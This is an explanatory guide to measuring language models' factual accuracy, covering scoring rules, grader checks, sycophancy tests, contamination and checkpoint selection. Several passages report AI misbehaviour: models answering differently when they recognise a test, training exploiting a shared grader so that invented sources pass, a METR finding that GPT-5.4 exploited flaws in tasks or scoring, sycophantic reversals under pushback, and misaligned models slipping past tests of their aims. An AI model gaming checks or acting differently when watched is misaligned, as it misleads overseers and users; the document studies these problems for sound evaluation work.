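A model with probability p of being right can expect p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points from answering. This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so a model that knows its own chances does best by following the instruction. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

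Suppose one model answers all of 100 questions and gets 70 right and 30 wrong. A second gets 60 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 30. Different scoring rules rank them differently:

| Scoring rule | Answers everything | Abstains on 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 70 | 60 |
| SimpleQA's F1 score | 70 | 71 |
| Correct minus wrong (t = 0.5) | 40 | 50 |
| Threshold t = 0.75 | −20 | 30 |

SimpleQA's F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. It penalises errors lightly, so the two models nearly tie. Under the threshold rule, the second model scores higher whenever t is above one third.

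The choice also matters for current models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a results page for a version launched in October 2026, reports a net score, the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. But Fable 5.1 gives the most correct answers, 68%, so it must be wrong on about 22% of the questions. Carbon's published figures imply about 59% correct and 5% wrong. With the penalty for t = 0.75, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2, although the models might abstain at different rates if the instructions stated that penalty.

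The benchmark's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported a rate of 86% and an accuracy of 57% for GPT-5.5 on the original version of the benchmark, so the model answered about 37% of all questions wrongly. The rate can rise even when a model improves. A model with 60 right answers, 10 wrong answers and 30 abstentions has a rate of 25%, while one with 90 right, 5 wrong and 5 abstentions has a rate of 50%.

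Kalai and colleagues want benchmark makers to change the scoring of the tests that already dominate public rankings, because those tests would still reward guessing if another hallucination test were added. A developer building a new evaluator can use the scoring rule from the start. The threshold t should depend on how harmful an error would be, so a higher value makes sense for medical questions than for trivia. The developer should choose it before seeing results and also report the counts of correct answers, errors and abstentions, so that readers can apply a different threshold.

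### Checking the grader against people

The developer has people mark a sample of the same responses, without seeing the grader's verdicts, to find out how often the grader is wrong. Fan and colleagues did this for HalluHard, in which an automatic judge decides whether a cited source exists and whether it supports the model's claim. Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from ten responses about research papers. This took them around ten hours because they had to understand the papers first.

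| Agreement on | Whether the source exists and is correct | Whether it supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two students | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| SAFE, an earlier method, with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

The judge was about as reliable as a person at checking references, but somewhat less reliable at checking content. The sample contained few claims, so the 87.9% figure has a margin of error of about six points either way. It also came from only one of HalluHard's four domains, so the judge's accuracy on legal and medical claims could differ.

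Overall agreement with people can also be high for a grader that never finds an error. If 90% of claims are true, a grader that accepts every claim will agree with people 90% of the time. The developer should therefore measure separately how often the grader accepts false claims and how often it rejects true ones. The sample should include answers from both versions of the model, because an update that changes the style of the answers may also change the grader's mistakes. A later section explains how to correct a comparison for these mistakes.

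### What short questions miss

Short questions are cheap to run and relatively easy to grade, but they test only a narrow skill. AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA Verified measure what a model can recall without tools. Models scored nearly perfectly on SimpleQA Verified when Haas and colleagues let them use tools, while the best score without tools in 2025 was 55.6. A developer whose product searches the web needs to test it with search as well.

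Under SimpleQA Verified's instructions, the grader also scores only the part of a response that directly answers the question, and ignores extra information unless it contradicts the reference answer. A model could give a painter's correct date of birth, add three invented facts about the painter's life and still receive full marks.

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* leaves open whether models that give more factual short answers also give more factual long ones. Fan and colleagues found that models abstained much more often on short questions than in long, open-ended answers, which is one reason for doubt. A model could therefore abstain when it should on a short test and still invent details in its normal replies.

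### Splitting long answers into claims

A grader can check a long answer by breaking it into separate claims. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to FActScore, a 2023 method by Min and colleagues. FActScore splits a response into atomic facts, which each state one thing, and reports the share that a reliable source supports. The sentence "She was born in Lagos in 1970 and won two awards" contains at least three: a place, a year and a number of awards. If a source supports two of these three, the score is 67%.

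Later methods check each claim by searching the web. In SAFE, for example, a language model writes the search queries and judges the claim from the results. But the model receives only short snippets of each page, so it may reject a true claim whose evidence is in a table or footnote. SAFE also searches separately for every claim, even when several concern the same person or event.

EAVer reduces this repetition by training one model to manage the whole check. The model groups related claims and rates its confidence in each. If its confidence is high for a whole group, it judges those claims directly. Otherwise, it searches once for the group and writes a short note of the evidence to use for the other claims. Zheng and colleagues trained it on 1,447 worked examples that Claude Opus 4.8 produced with access to the correct labels.

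The table compares methods on FaStFact-Bench, whose claims people had labelled by hand. Macro-F1 averages a method's performance on supported and unsupported claims, giving the two groups equal weight. The last column shows how often each method accepted a claim that people had marked as unsupported.

| Method | Searches per response | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 35.9 | 64.6 | 47% |
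| SAFE | 106.9 | 62.1 | 66% |
| EAVer (based on Qwen3-8B) | 3.1 | 74.1 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 72.2 | 42% |

EAVer was the most accurate and used far fewer searches, but it still accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims, and 42% on a second benchmark. Missing unsupported claims can make a drop in accuracy look smaller than it is. Suppose the current model makes 60 unsupported claims and the new checkpoint makes 100. A grader that misses 36% of unsupported claims would find about 38 and 64, so the measured gap would be about 26 instead of 40, even if the grader never rejected a true claim.

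Opus 4.8 did nearly as well without searching, presumably because it had already memorized many of the facts. Relying on a grader's memory is risky when the grader and the model being tested come from the same developer, since both may have learned the same errors.

The share of supported claims also doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. A model that makes ten claims, eight of them supported, scores 80%. If an update leads it to make only four safe claims, it scores 100% but gives the user half as many supported claims. The developer can reveal this by also reporting the number of supported claims per answer, or by checking answers against a list of facts that a good answer must include.

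### Conversations with cited sources

HalluHard tests whether errors build up over a conversation. Its 950 opening questions cover legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines (250 each) and programming (200). The model must cite a source for each factual claim. After each of its first two answers, another language model writes a natural follow-up question, so every conversation has three turns. For all topics except programming, a judge extracts claims from the answers and looks up the evidence, opening full web pages and PDFs if necessary. A claim fails if its source is wrong or does not support it. For programming, the judge checks the whole response for packages or functions that do not exist.

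The published results are from February 2026 and cover models that are no longer the newest. With web search, the average failure rate across the four domains fell from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning.

Search mainly reduced citations of wrong sources. On research questions, Opus 4.5 with search cited a wrong source for 7.0% of claims, but the cited source did not support the content of 29.5%. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 6.4% and 51.6%. Checking only that a cited paper exists would have missed most of these failures.

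On the three topics that require citations, failure rates rose in later turns. Fan and colleagues attribute this partly to models relying on their own earlier mistakes, since 3% to 20% of the wrong references in the first turn reappeared later. In programming, the rate fell, apparently because the conversations moved from broad requests to narrow fixes. A single-turn test could therefore overstate or understate the failure rate in a full conversation.

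The design has two drawbacks for comparing versions of a model. It measures whether the sources support the claims, so a true statement with a poor citation counts as a failure. And because each follow-up depends on the previous answer, two versions get different questions after the first turn. A developer can write the follow-ups in advance, but they may then fit some conversations badly.

### Questions about recent events

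Questions about events that happened after a model's training data ends test whether the model recognises that its knowledge may be out of date. It cannot have learned about these events in training, so it should search for and use the latest information if it has web access, and abstain if it doesn't.

Models with search still make such mistakes. Tom's Guide's *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?* informally tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. All three correctly named the winner of the 2026 World Cup, but Claude named the iPhone 17 series as the newest after the iPhone 18 Pro had come out, and only ChatGPT correctly named Anthropic's newest flagship model. Five questions are too few to rank the chatbots, but they show that a search tool does not guarantee up-to-date answers.

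The main difficulty with this design is that the questions go out of date quickly. The developer needs new questions and reference answers for each round, so the sets tend to be small and scores from different rounds are hard to compare. A new checkpoint may also have been trained on later data than the current model, which would give it an advantage unrelated to the update being tested. Using only events from after both models' training data ends helps, as does testing both models on the same day, since search results change. Even then, the results show little about whether the update damaged the model's older knowledge.

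### Stating a mistaken belief first

Every design so far can miss sycophancy if the questions are neutral. As Ibrahim and colleagues found, training for warmth increased errors most when the user revealed a feeling or a false belief. A developer can test for this by asking each question twice, once plainly and once after a mistaken belief:

- What is the capital of Australia?
- I'm fairly sure the capital of Australia is Sydney. Can you confirm what it is?

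The paired difference is the accuracy on the plain questions minus the accuracy on the same questions with the false belief. Because the facts are the same in both versions, the difficulty of the questions mostly cancels out. Continuing the running example with invented figures:

| Correct answers, of 1,000 | Current model | New checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 680 | 640 |
| False belief stated first | 650 | 540 |
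| Paired difference | 3 points | 10 points |

Accuracy falls by 4 points on the plain questions but by 11 when users state a false belief. The extra 7-point drop suggests that the update made the model more sycophantic as well as less accurate.

The individual pairs are also worth checking. The new checkpoint's net loss of 100 answers might consist of 120 that changed from right to wrong and 20 that changed from wrong to right. Some changes in both directions are normal, because models do not always give the same answer twice. The developer can estimate this variation by asking the plain question a second time.

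A third version of the question, in which the user states the correct answer, helps detect models that contradict every user. Such models would do well if the user's stated belief were always false. The false beliefs should also be plausible, since few models would agree that the capital of Australia is Paris. Wrong answers that people or other models often give are a good source.

A separate test is to disagree with the model after it has answered. In the University College London and UNESCO study, researchers asked 15 models to assess common climate misconceptions. Accuracy did not change when users only introduced themselves as climate scientists, policy advisers or climate sceptics, but it fell by 30–35% after several rounds in which users confidently argued back. In most cases, the model changed its answer after the first objection, a simple statement that the answer did not seem right.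 A developer should include both tests and report them separately, since a model may answer correctly when a user states a belief at the start but change its answer when challenged.

### Disputed and changing facts

Someone has to decide which answers count as correct. Cheng and colleagues rely on Wikipedia, while Jackson and colleagues use official documentation and other authoritative publications. Fan and colleagues had domain experts review their questions. Each choice affects the results. An answer key based on Wikipedia, for example, will contain Wikipedia's mistakes. If the people who trained the new checkpoint also settle disputes about the answers, they may favour it without meaning to. The developer can prevent this by having someone else settle them without knowing which version gave which answer.

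When reliable sources conflict, Haas and colleagues remove the question. That is reasonable for an obscure date. But a developer should keep questions about well-established facts on vaccines or climate change even if many people doubt those facts, because training for approval is most likely to cause errors on those questions.

Where experts are uncertain, an evaluator can include questions about the state of the evidence. These questions still have documented answers. The climate study, for example, tested whether models knew how confidently climate scientists support various conclusions of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. This was the hardest of the study's tests of climate knowledge. Leading models got about 78% of the questions right, and the smallest open models got 47%.

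The simplest way to handle facts that change is to include a date in the question. Cheng and colleagues, for instance, ask who was the US president in 1995, so the answer stays the same. If a test has to ask about the present, the developer should record the dates between which each answer is valid, and remove or update the question when its answer expires.

A question may need replacing because it is faulty, has leaked into training data or has become too easy. For version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis cut the set from 6,000 questions to 3,000. It removed the 600 it had previously published and many that had become too easy, corrected ambiguous or wrong ones and added new ones. Most models then scored lower because the test had changed, so the firm warns against comparing scores across versions. A developer comparing two models should remove any retired question from both models'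 results, and should record the reason for retiring it before checking which model benefits.

Professional fact-checkers can help set and maintain an evaluator's answers. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested how chatbots handle false claims circulating online. Several models repeated misinformation both before and after the charity published its corrections (Full Fact, 2026).

The charity Full Fact then began a regular benchmark. *A benchmark for AI to build trust* describes the plan to ask leading models the same questions every day and judge the answers by the editorial standards that Full Fact applies to public figures. The benchmark assesses factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and civic responsibility, which includes balance on democratic questions.

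The first results appeared in Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Researchers put 22 questions to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report. The chatbots were usually right and resisted well-known falsehoods, but often gave outdated information. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Several chatbots gave the weekly payment to asylum seekers as £8.86, a rate that had risen to £9.95 in June 2025.

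Asking every day revealed errors that a single test could have missed. When asked when England last won a major football trophy, several models answered 2022 on some days and 2025 on others. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won its latest European title. The fact-checkers could also explain some errors. Gemini's figure of 12,210 small-boat arrivals in the first half of 2026 wrongly included 1 August, because Gemini had subtracted only July's arrivals from a total that ran to that day.

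Full Fact's benchmark adds judges who do not work for the developers, experience with disputed claims and a record of how answers change over time, but it can't replace a developer's own evaluator. With 22 questions, one changed answer moves the score by 4.5 points, more than the loss in the running example. Full Fact also plans to publish its results in full, so developers could train on the questions and answers. A developer can still use its methods, especially daily repetition and outside fact-checkers, with a larger set of private questions.

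## Keeping the evaluator independent of training

A private question set measures accuracy reliably only while training stays independent of it. A developer can lose that independence in several ways, most of which require no intent to cheat.

| How independence is lost | Typical sign | Safeguard | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions or paraphrases enter the training data | Higher scores on old questions than on equivalent new ones | Private questions, or new ones written to the old specification | Outsiders can't check private questions, and new ones are expensive |
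| The reward and the evaluator share a grader or evidence source | Scores rise, but human checkers see no improvement | A grader from another model family | A second grader to validate |
| Staff choose checkpoints by the score | The chosen checkpoint does worse on fresh questions | Fewer queries and less detailed results | Slower feedback |
| The developer funds or edits the test | Changes to the test tend to favour its models | An outside organisation holds the answers | Delay, and less insight into individual errors |
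| The model recognises the test | It answers similar requests from users differently | Questions that resemble real requests | More work to write and grade them |

A model that recognises a test may answer more carefully than in ordinary use, so its score can overstate the accuracy users get.

### Questions that leak into training data

Contamination is the presence of test questions in training data. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual language benchmark, notes that contamination can sometimes be detected afterwards but never undone. Its makers therefore keep the test set private and publish only separate sample questions.

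Many benchmarks, like *NitiBench+*, have a public and a private part, so a gap between the two scores can reveal a leak. For MASK, the honesty test, Scale Labs collected both parts through the same process and from the same pool of writers to keep them comparable. The FACTS tests have similar splits, such as 711 public and 811 private questions about images. But Cheng and colleagues report the average of the public and private FACTS scores, so a leak that raised the public score by 10 points would raise the published one by 5.

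Similar scores on development and test questions do not prove that neither set leaked into training. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) tested three small models on whether one sentence follows from another. One of them, mDeBERTa, got every English development question right but only 89% of the test questions. Its makers had trained it on the development questions, according to its documentation. Another, XLM-R-large, scored 99.8% on the development questions and 100% on the test questions. It had probably seen both sets, because it scored only 52% in languages whose questions had not leaked.

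A more reliable check is to write new questions to the old specification. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* to make GSM1k, the private counterpart of the GSM8K arithmetic problems. Human writers saw three of the old problems and wrote new ones with the same number of steps. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing its answer, and the team discarded any problem for which the answers disagreed. After further checks and matching the size of the answers to those in GSM8K, 1,205 of the 2,108 new problems remained.

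Zhang and colleagues also had to show that the new problems were no harder than those in GSM8K, since harder problems would also lower scores. People trying to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Two language models that predated GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

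Matching the difficulty of a new question set to that of the old one is harder for factual questions, because two questions of the same form can cover facts that are not equally well known. A developer can test both sets on several unrelated models that are unlikely to have been trained on either, and adjust the new set until those models score about the same on both.

Rewording old questions takes less work than writing new ones, but it misses some leaks. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, analysed models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. A model trained on the original wording scored about 19 points higher on the originals than on the paraphrases, after subtracting the same difference for a clean model. The same check found no advantage for a model trained on the paraphrases, but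 comparing the paraphrases with newly written questions revealed an advantage of 33 points.

Subtracting the clean model's result is necessary because rewording can change a question's difficulty. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases.

### How much leaks inflate scores

On GSM1k, the largest drop from the old problems to the new ones was 8%, less than the 13% that *NitiBench+* cites. Nearly all models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, but the leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to have larger drops (squared rank correlation of 0.36), which suggests that memorisation explains part of the drop.

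Zhang and colleagues think the strongest models did well mainly because they had learned to do arithmetic, even if they had also seen the old problems. Leaked questions probably inflate factual scores more than arithmetic scores, because a model that can work out a new sum still can't work out an obscure date it never learned.

Xiao and Cheng compared 47 public models, such as Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, on original and reworded questions from four benchmarks. The models ranked almost identically on both versions (correlation 0.997), and none moved more than three places. For the typical model, the difference due to contamination was zero. In 95% of cases it was at most 3.5 points, though it reached 16.4 points for one model on GSM8K.

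These results are reassuring for someone choosing between models with very different scores, but less so for a developer checking an update. The smallest effect the method could reliably detect was between 3.4 and 5 points, depending on the benchmark. A leak could therefore go undetected while hiding most or all of the 4-point loss in the running example.

If the old and new versions of a model come from the same pretrained model, any test questions that leaked during pretraining will have raised both scores, so much of the effect cancels out when the two are compared. The main danger is a leak in the data used for the update, which raises only the new version's score. Developers can search that data for the test questions, but a search for matching text will miss paraphrases.

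Two studies from 2026 compared newer models on public and private questions. One of them, *GIM*, a test that combines several cognitive skills, found a correlation of about 0.97 between public and private results across 47 model configurations, and no configuration stood out as doing better on the public questions.

In *MCP-Atlas*, Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) found larger gaps between public and private scores on tasks that require software tools. They randomly divided 1,000 tasks into equal public and private halves and tested 20 models. The gap ranged from −0.8 to +9.6 points, and averaged 8.4 for OpenAI's models, 5.2 for Google's, 4.8 for Anthropic's and 3.8 for open-source models.

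Bandi and colleagues treat these gaps as a reason to investigate, not as evidence of contamination. A random split can easily make one half a few points easier for every model, which might explain much of the average gap. The split is less likely to explain the differences between developers, but there were only a few models from each.

### A grader shared with the reward

An evaluator is not independent of training if its grader also sets the training reward, even if the developer keeps every question secret. Suppose the grader accepts half of the wrong answers that cite an invented source, and makes no other mistakes. Training rewards those answers, so the new checkpoint produces more of them.

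| Of 1,000 answers | Current model | New checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 680 | 640 |
| Wrong, with an invented source | 40 | 140 |
| Marked correct by the shared grader | 700 | 710 |
| Marked correct by a grader that accepts only 10% of invented sources | 684 | 654 |

With the shared grader, a loss of 40 correct answers looks like a gain of 10. The other grader is also imperfect but still reveals most of the loss.

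In the image-based part of FACTS, Cheng and colleagues checked their automated judge against contradictions that people had marked in the answers. The judge missed about 22% of the contradictions, and more than a third of those it flagged were false alarms. If a developer used this judge for both the reward and the test, training could favour answers with contradictions that the judge misses, and the test would miss them too.

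The evaluator also loses independence if it relies on the same evidence as the reward. If both check answers against Wikipedia, the model learns Wikipedia's mistakes during training and the evaluator marks them correct. The developer can catch these mistakes by checking a sample of the answers against primary sources, though this takes longer.

A grader from another model family is less likely to have the weaknesses that training has exploited. Bandi and colleagues had three models from different developers grade every task. Each model's score varied by 2.1 to 4.6 points depending on the grader. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked second with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader, third with GPT-5.4 and fifth with Claude Opus 4.6, so the Claude grader showed no sign of favouring the newer Claude model. But the variation is as large as the loss in the running example, so both versions need the same grader.

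Using a grader from a different model family does not make its errors fully independent of those of the model being trained. On one set of public benchmarks, scores from different developers' models had a correlation of about 0.5. Part of that correlation arises because some questions are hard for every model, and the benchmarks tested answering rather than grading. A grader from another developer may still have learned some of the same falsehoods, so people need to check its marking.

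### Choosing checkpoints by the score

Even if the questions and the grader stay independent, a team that uses the score to choose a checkpoint will overestimate that checkpoint's accuracy. On 500 questions, the measured accuracy of a model with a true accuracy of 70% typically differs from the true value by about 2 percentage points (the standard error, √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500)).

Suppose the team tries 50 equally good checkpoints whose scores have independent errors. The highest of the 50 scores is on average about 2.25 standard errors above the true value, so the top checkpoint will appear about 4.6 points more accurate than it is.

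In practice the checkpoints' errors are correlated, because all the checkpoints answer the same questions and tend to fail on the same ones. If the test happens to contain many questions they can all answer, every score goes up, including the current model's, so this shared luck mostly cancels out when the team compares versions. A checkpoint can get ahead by luck only on questions where its answers differ from the others'. If ρ is the correlation between the checkpoints' scores, the expected inflation is 4.6 × √(1 − ρ) points.

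*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) measured such correlations among publicly available versions of the same model. The table applies the paper's medians to the example of 50 checkpoints.

| Scores compared | Correlation | Expected inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 4.6 points |
| GSM8K | 0.44 | 3.4 points |
| Average of six benchmarks | 0.71 | 2.5 points |
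| TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods | 0.83 | 1.9 points |

Versions of one model that differed only in their preference training had a correlation of 0.81, which would inflate the winner's score by about 2 points. In the running example, that would hide half of the loss. The inflation is smaller if some checkpoints really are better than others, because part of the winner's lead is then real. Using more questions also reduces the inflation, but halving it takes four times as many.

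The correlation depends on how the developer calculates the score. For five versions of a small Qwen model, it was 0.90 when the score pooled all the questions from two benchmarks, but 0.46 when each benchmark counted equally, because the smaller benchmark then caused most of the random variation. Developers should therefore estimate the correlation for the score they use to choose checkpoints.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) documented this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested in the month before it released Llama 4. Chatbot Arena measures preference rather than accuracy, but choosing the highest score inflates it in the same way. To demonstrate this, they entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

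The usual size of the advantage is less clear. Singh and colleagues report in one place that testing 10 versions gained about 100 points in their simulation, and in another that testing 20 gained about 50. Some of them work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

Yang and Chen estimate that testing 27 related versions of a model inflates the best score about as much as testing 5 to 19 independent ones. But ordinary chance was a bigger problem on the leaderboard they examined. In 391 of the 394 pairs they looked at of neighbouring models from different developers, the gap was too small to be convincing even if neither developer had tested any other version.

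Singh and colleagues want leaderboards to publish every score and limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. Internally, a developer can similarly record every evaluator run and who saw the result. It can also retest the chosen checkpoint on fresh questions, which removes the inflation completely but uses up questions that are expensive to write.

### Answering many queries from one test set

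Inflation can be much worse when a team uses each result to design the next update. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random features and a random label, so no method could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy.

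A classifier built from 500 features that happened to correlate with the labels in both the training and held-out sets scored over 63% on the held-out examples. If 50 classifiers had been chosen in advance, the best of them would have gained only about 1 percentage point by luck.

Dwork and colleagues' solution, the reusable holdout, limits what each query reveals. One version, called Thresholdout, needs two sets of data. In a factual evaluator, these could be a working set that the team can study freely and a locked set that only a custodian can see:

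1. The custodian chooses a threshold, such as 4 points, and a budget, such as 10 corrections, and adds a little random noise to the threshold.
2. For each checkpoint, the custodian measures accuracy on both sets.
3. If the two results differ by less than the noisy threshold, the custodian reports the result from the working set. The team learns only that the locked set roughly agrees.
4. If they differ by more, the custodian reports the result from the locked set with some noise added, and deducts one correction from the budget.
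5. When the budget runs out, the custodian stops answering, and the team needs a new locked set.

For instance, if a checkpoint scores 70% on the working set and 68% on the locked set, the team sees 70%. If it scores 74% and 66%, the team might see 66.5% and use up one of its corrections. In the random-data experiment, this method prevented the false discovery.

If the team checks an update using a 4-point threshold, accuracy on the locked set could fall by nearly 4 points without the team finding out. But a smaller threshold would use up the budget quickly, because two sets of 500 questions often differ by 3 points by chance.

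The mathematical guarantee also requires far more questions than any developer has. Answering 50 queries to within 4 points, with 95% confidence and a budget of one correction, would take about 8 million questions under the formula. If the team had fixed all 50 checkpoints in advance, a standard bound would require about 2,400. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use, and they chose less strict ones for the experiment.

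The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed for machine learning competitions, needs only one test set:

1. The organiser chooses a step size, such as 2 points, and records the first score as the best so far.
2. If a new submission beats the best score by more than the step size, the organiser publishes its score, rounded to a multiple of the step, and records that as the new best.
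3. Otherwise, the organiser just repeats the old best score.

If the best published score is 68%, the evaluator reports 68% for a checkpoint that scores 69.1% and 70% for one that scores 70.3%. Competitors can't exploit small random differences because they never see them. The published score can also rise only a limited number of times, however many submissions there are, which limits how much anyone can learn about the held-out answers.

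Blum and Hardt's second version sets the step automatically by comparing the two models question by question and requiring an improvement of more than one standard error of the difference. If two checkpoints differ in correctness on 100 of 500 questions, the step is about 2 percentage points.

The Ladder has a serious limitation as a release gate because it reports only improvements. A checkpoint whose accuracy has fallen to 64% gets the same answer, 68%, as one whose accuracy has not changed. A yes-or-no test is more suitable. Dwork and colleagues describe one called SparseValidate, which could test whether a checkpoint's accuracy is below a fixed minimum. It limits both the total number of queries and the number of yes answers. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also gives only yes-or-no answers.

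All these limits have to apply to the whole company. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of examples the Ladder needs rises in proportion to the number of accounts a competitor has. Likewise, ten teams with separate query limits can together learn far more than one team.

It is less clear how often teams need such protection. In a simulated attack, Blum and Hardt submitted random answers, kept the ones with better scores and combined them by majority vote. This greatly inflated the score on an ordinary leaderboard but had little effect on the Ladder. In 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, however, they found little overfitting, and the Ladder's ranking was nearly the same as the ordinary one.

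Their explanation is that people who only check whether a new submission clearly beats the old one are already behaving much like the Ladder. This suggests that a developer who runs the evaluator a few times and ignores small differences faces little risk. The risk is greater if software tries hundreds of training settings and automatically keeps any that raise the score.

### Who holds the answers

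A developer that writes, runs and edits its own test can influence the result without training on the test. It might drop questions that its model gets wrong, or change the grading rules after seeing the scores. An outside organisation that holds the answers can prevent this, provided it is independent.

Many public tests have closer ties to model developers. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), an earlier Google test of whether answers stick to a supplied document, thanks the company's Gemini team for support and access to models. Such ties don't show that a test is biased, but outsiders can't check its private questions for bias.

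OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) advises outside testers to use private or newly written tasks where possible, and to check whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. It also advises them to report how they looked for contamination and faulty questions, and how any confirmed cases affected the score. For comparisons between models, OpenAI recommends keeping the tasks, scoring and computing budget the same.

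To show why such checks matter, OpenAI cites a test of GPT-5.4 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates how long a person would need for tasks that the model has an even chance of completing. The estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when reviewers excluded successes in which the model had exploited flaws in the tasks or scoring. The guidance does not discuss who should hold the questions and answers.

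The custodian of a test can give out the questions but withhold the answers, as in a typical Kaggle competition. This is simple, but a developer could look up the answers to factual questions. Alternatively, the custodian can keep both and send the questions to the developer's servers only during the test. The developer could still record them, as Zhang and colleagues recognised when they tested commercial models on GSM1k. They thought companies were unlikely to train on the questions, but kept a few in reserve in case they did.

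The questions are safest when the custodian runs the model on its own computers, but then the developer has to trust the custodian with an unreleased model. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) mentions testing by a trusted third party as one remedy, but argues for publishing questions in a form that models can't learn from.

Outside custody also makes mistakes harder to find. The developer can't see which questions its model got wrong, and other researchers can't check the answer key. Publishing the questions once they are retired solves part of this problem. Zhang and colleagues promised to release GSM1k by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open-source models reached 95%. A developer's custodian could make a similar promise for each set of questions.

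## Training on the evaluator or keeping it for choosing between models

A developer who keeps an evaluator out of training gives up questions and a grader that could help make the model more accurate. In the running example, the developer could train the new checkpoint on the 1,000 held-out questions until it answers 700 correctly, but would then need a second evaluator to find out whether the checkpoint had become more accurate in general.

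### Discarding failures or training them until they pass

The essay on detecting misaligned models discussed earlier calculates what a developer loses by training on a test. It concerns tests of a model's aims, but the same arithmetic applies to tests of accuracy. Suppose 10% of a developer's ideas for an update produce a good model, meaning one at least as accurate as the current model. The developer has a test that correctly classifies 90% of good models and 90% of bad models.

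| Of 100 candidate models | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10 | 90 |
| Pass the test | 9 | 9 |
| Fail the test | 1 | 81 |

Of every 100 candidates, 18 pass and 9 of those are good. So if the developer discards each candidate that fails and builds a new one from a different idea, the first to pass has a 50% chance of being good. Getting one to pass takes between five and six attempts on average.

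Alternatively, the developer could train the failing candidates until they pass. The essay assumes that the test is easy to circumvent, so a slight change lets a bad model pass without making it good. Eventually all 100 candidates pass but only the original 10 are good, so the probability that a passing model is good stays near 10%. Similarly, asking strangers to translate one phrase is a poor test of their French if they know the phrase in advance, because people who speak no French can look it up.

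Even a test kept out of training helps little if good models are rare and the test is weak. The essay concedes that if 1% of candidates are good, and good models pass only twice as often as bad ones, a candidate that passes has a 2% chance of being good. More tests help if their mistakes are unrelated. In the first example, a second test as reliable as the first would raise the probability from 50% to 90%.

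The calculation also assumes that the candidates are independent. Developers usually use earlier scores to decide what to try next, which inflates the scores of the models they choose. Their candidates also tend to share faults. If every candidate is trained with the same reward from thumbs-up clicks, all of them may become less accurate. A developer who keeps rejecting the ones that fail the test will then eventually release one whose loss of accuracy the test happened to miss.

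### How far the argument applies to accuracy

The 10% figure depends on the test being easy to circumvent. A test of aims plausibly is, because a model can change its behavior in the test without changing its aims, and nobody can inspect those aims directly. A factual test can be harder to circumvent. If the developer draws new questions each time and a program checks for an exact answer, a model has to know more facts, or abstain more sensibly, to score better. Grading long answers with a language model is easier to exploit than this kind of exact check.

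In the example, 81 bad models failed the test. Suppose that training on the test makes a share f of them accurate and only teaches the rest to pass. Then 10 + 81f of the 100 candidates are good, which is more than half when f is above 49%. Training on the test would therefore beat discarding failures if it repaired at least half of the 81. But the developer can't measure f with the same test, because every model passes it after training.

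A published reply to the essay makes a similar point more generally, using Bayes' rule:

odds that a passing model is good = (pass rate of good models / pass rate of bad models) × odds before the test

Without training on the test, the example gives 9 × 1/9 = 1, or even odds. Training on the test usually lowers the ratio of pass rates, but it can also raise the odds that a model is good before testing. If training raised the share of good models to 60% and every model then passed, 60% of the passing models would be good, compared with 50% from only discarding failures.

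The reply therefore rejects both always holding a test out and always training on it, since some tests are more useful in training and others are more useful held out. The budget matters too, because a developer who can afford only one or two training runs can't discard five failures. If there is money for several runs, the reply recommends using a good test to learn which training methods work and dropping the ones that don't, instead of drawing candidates at random until one passes.

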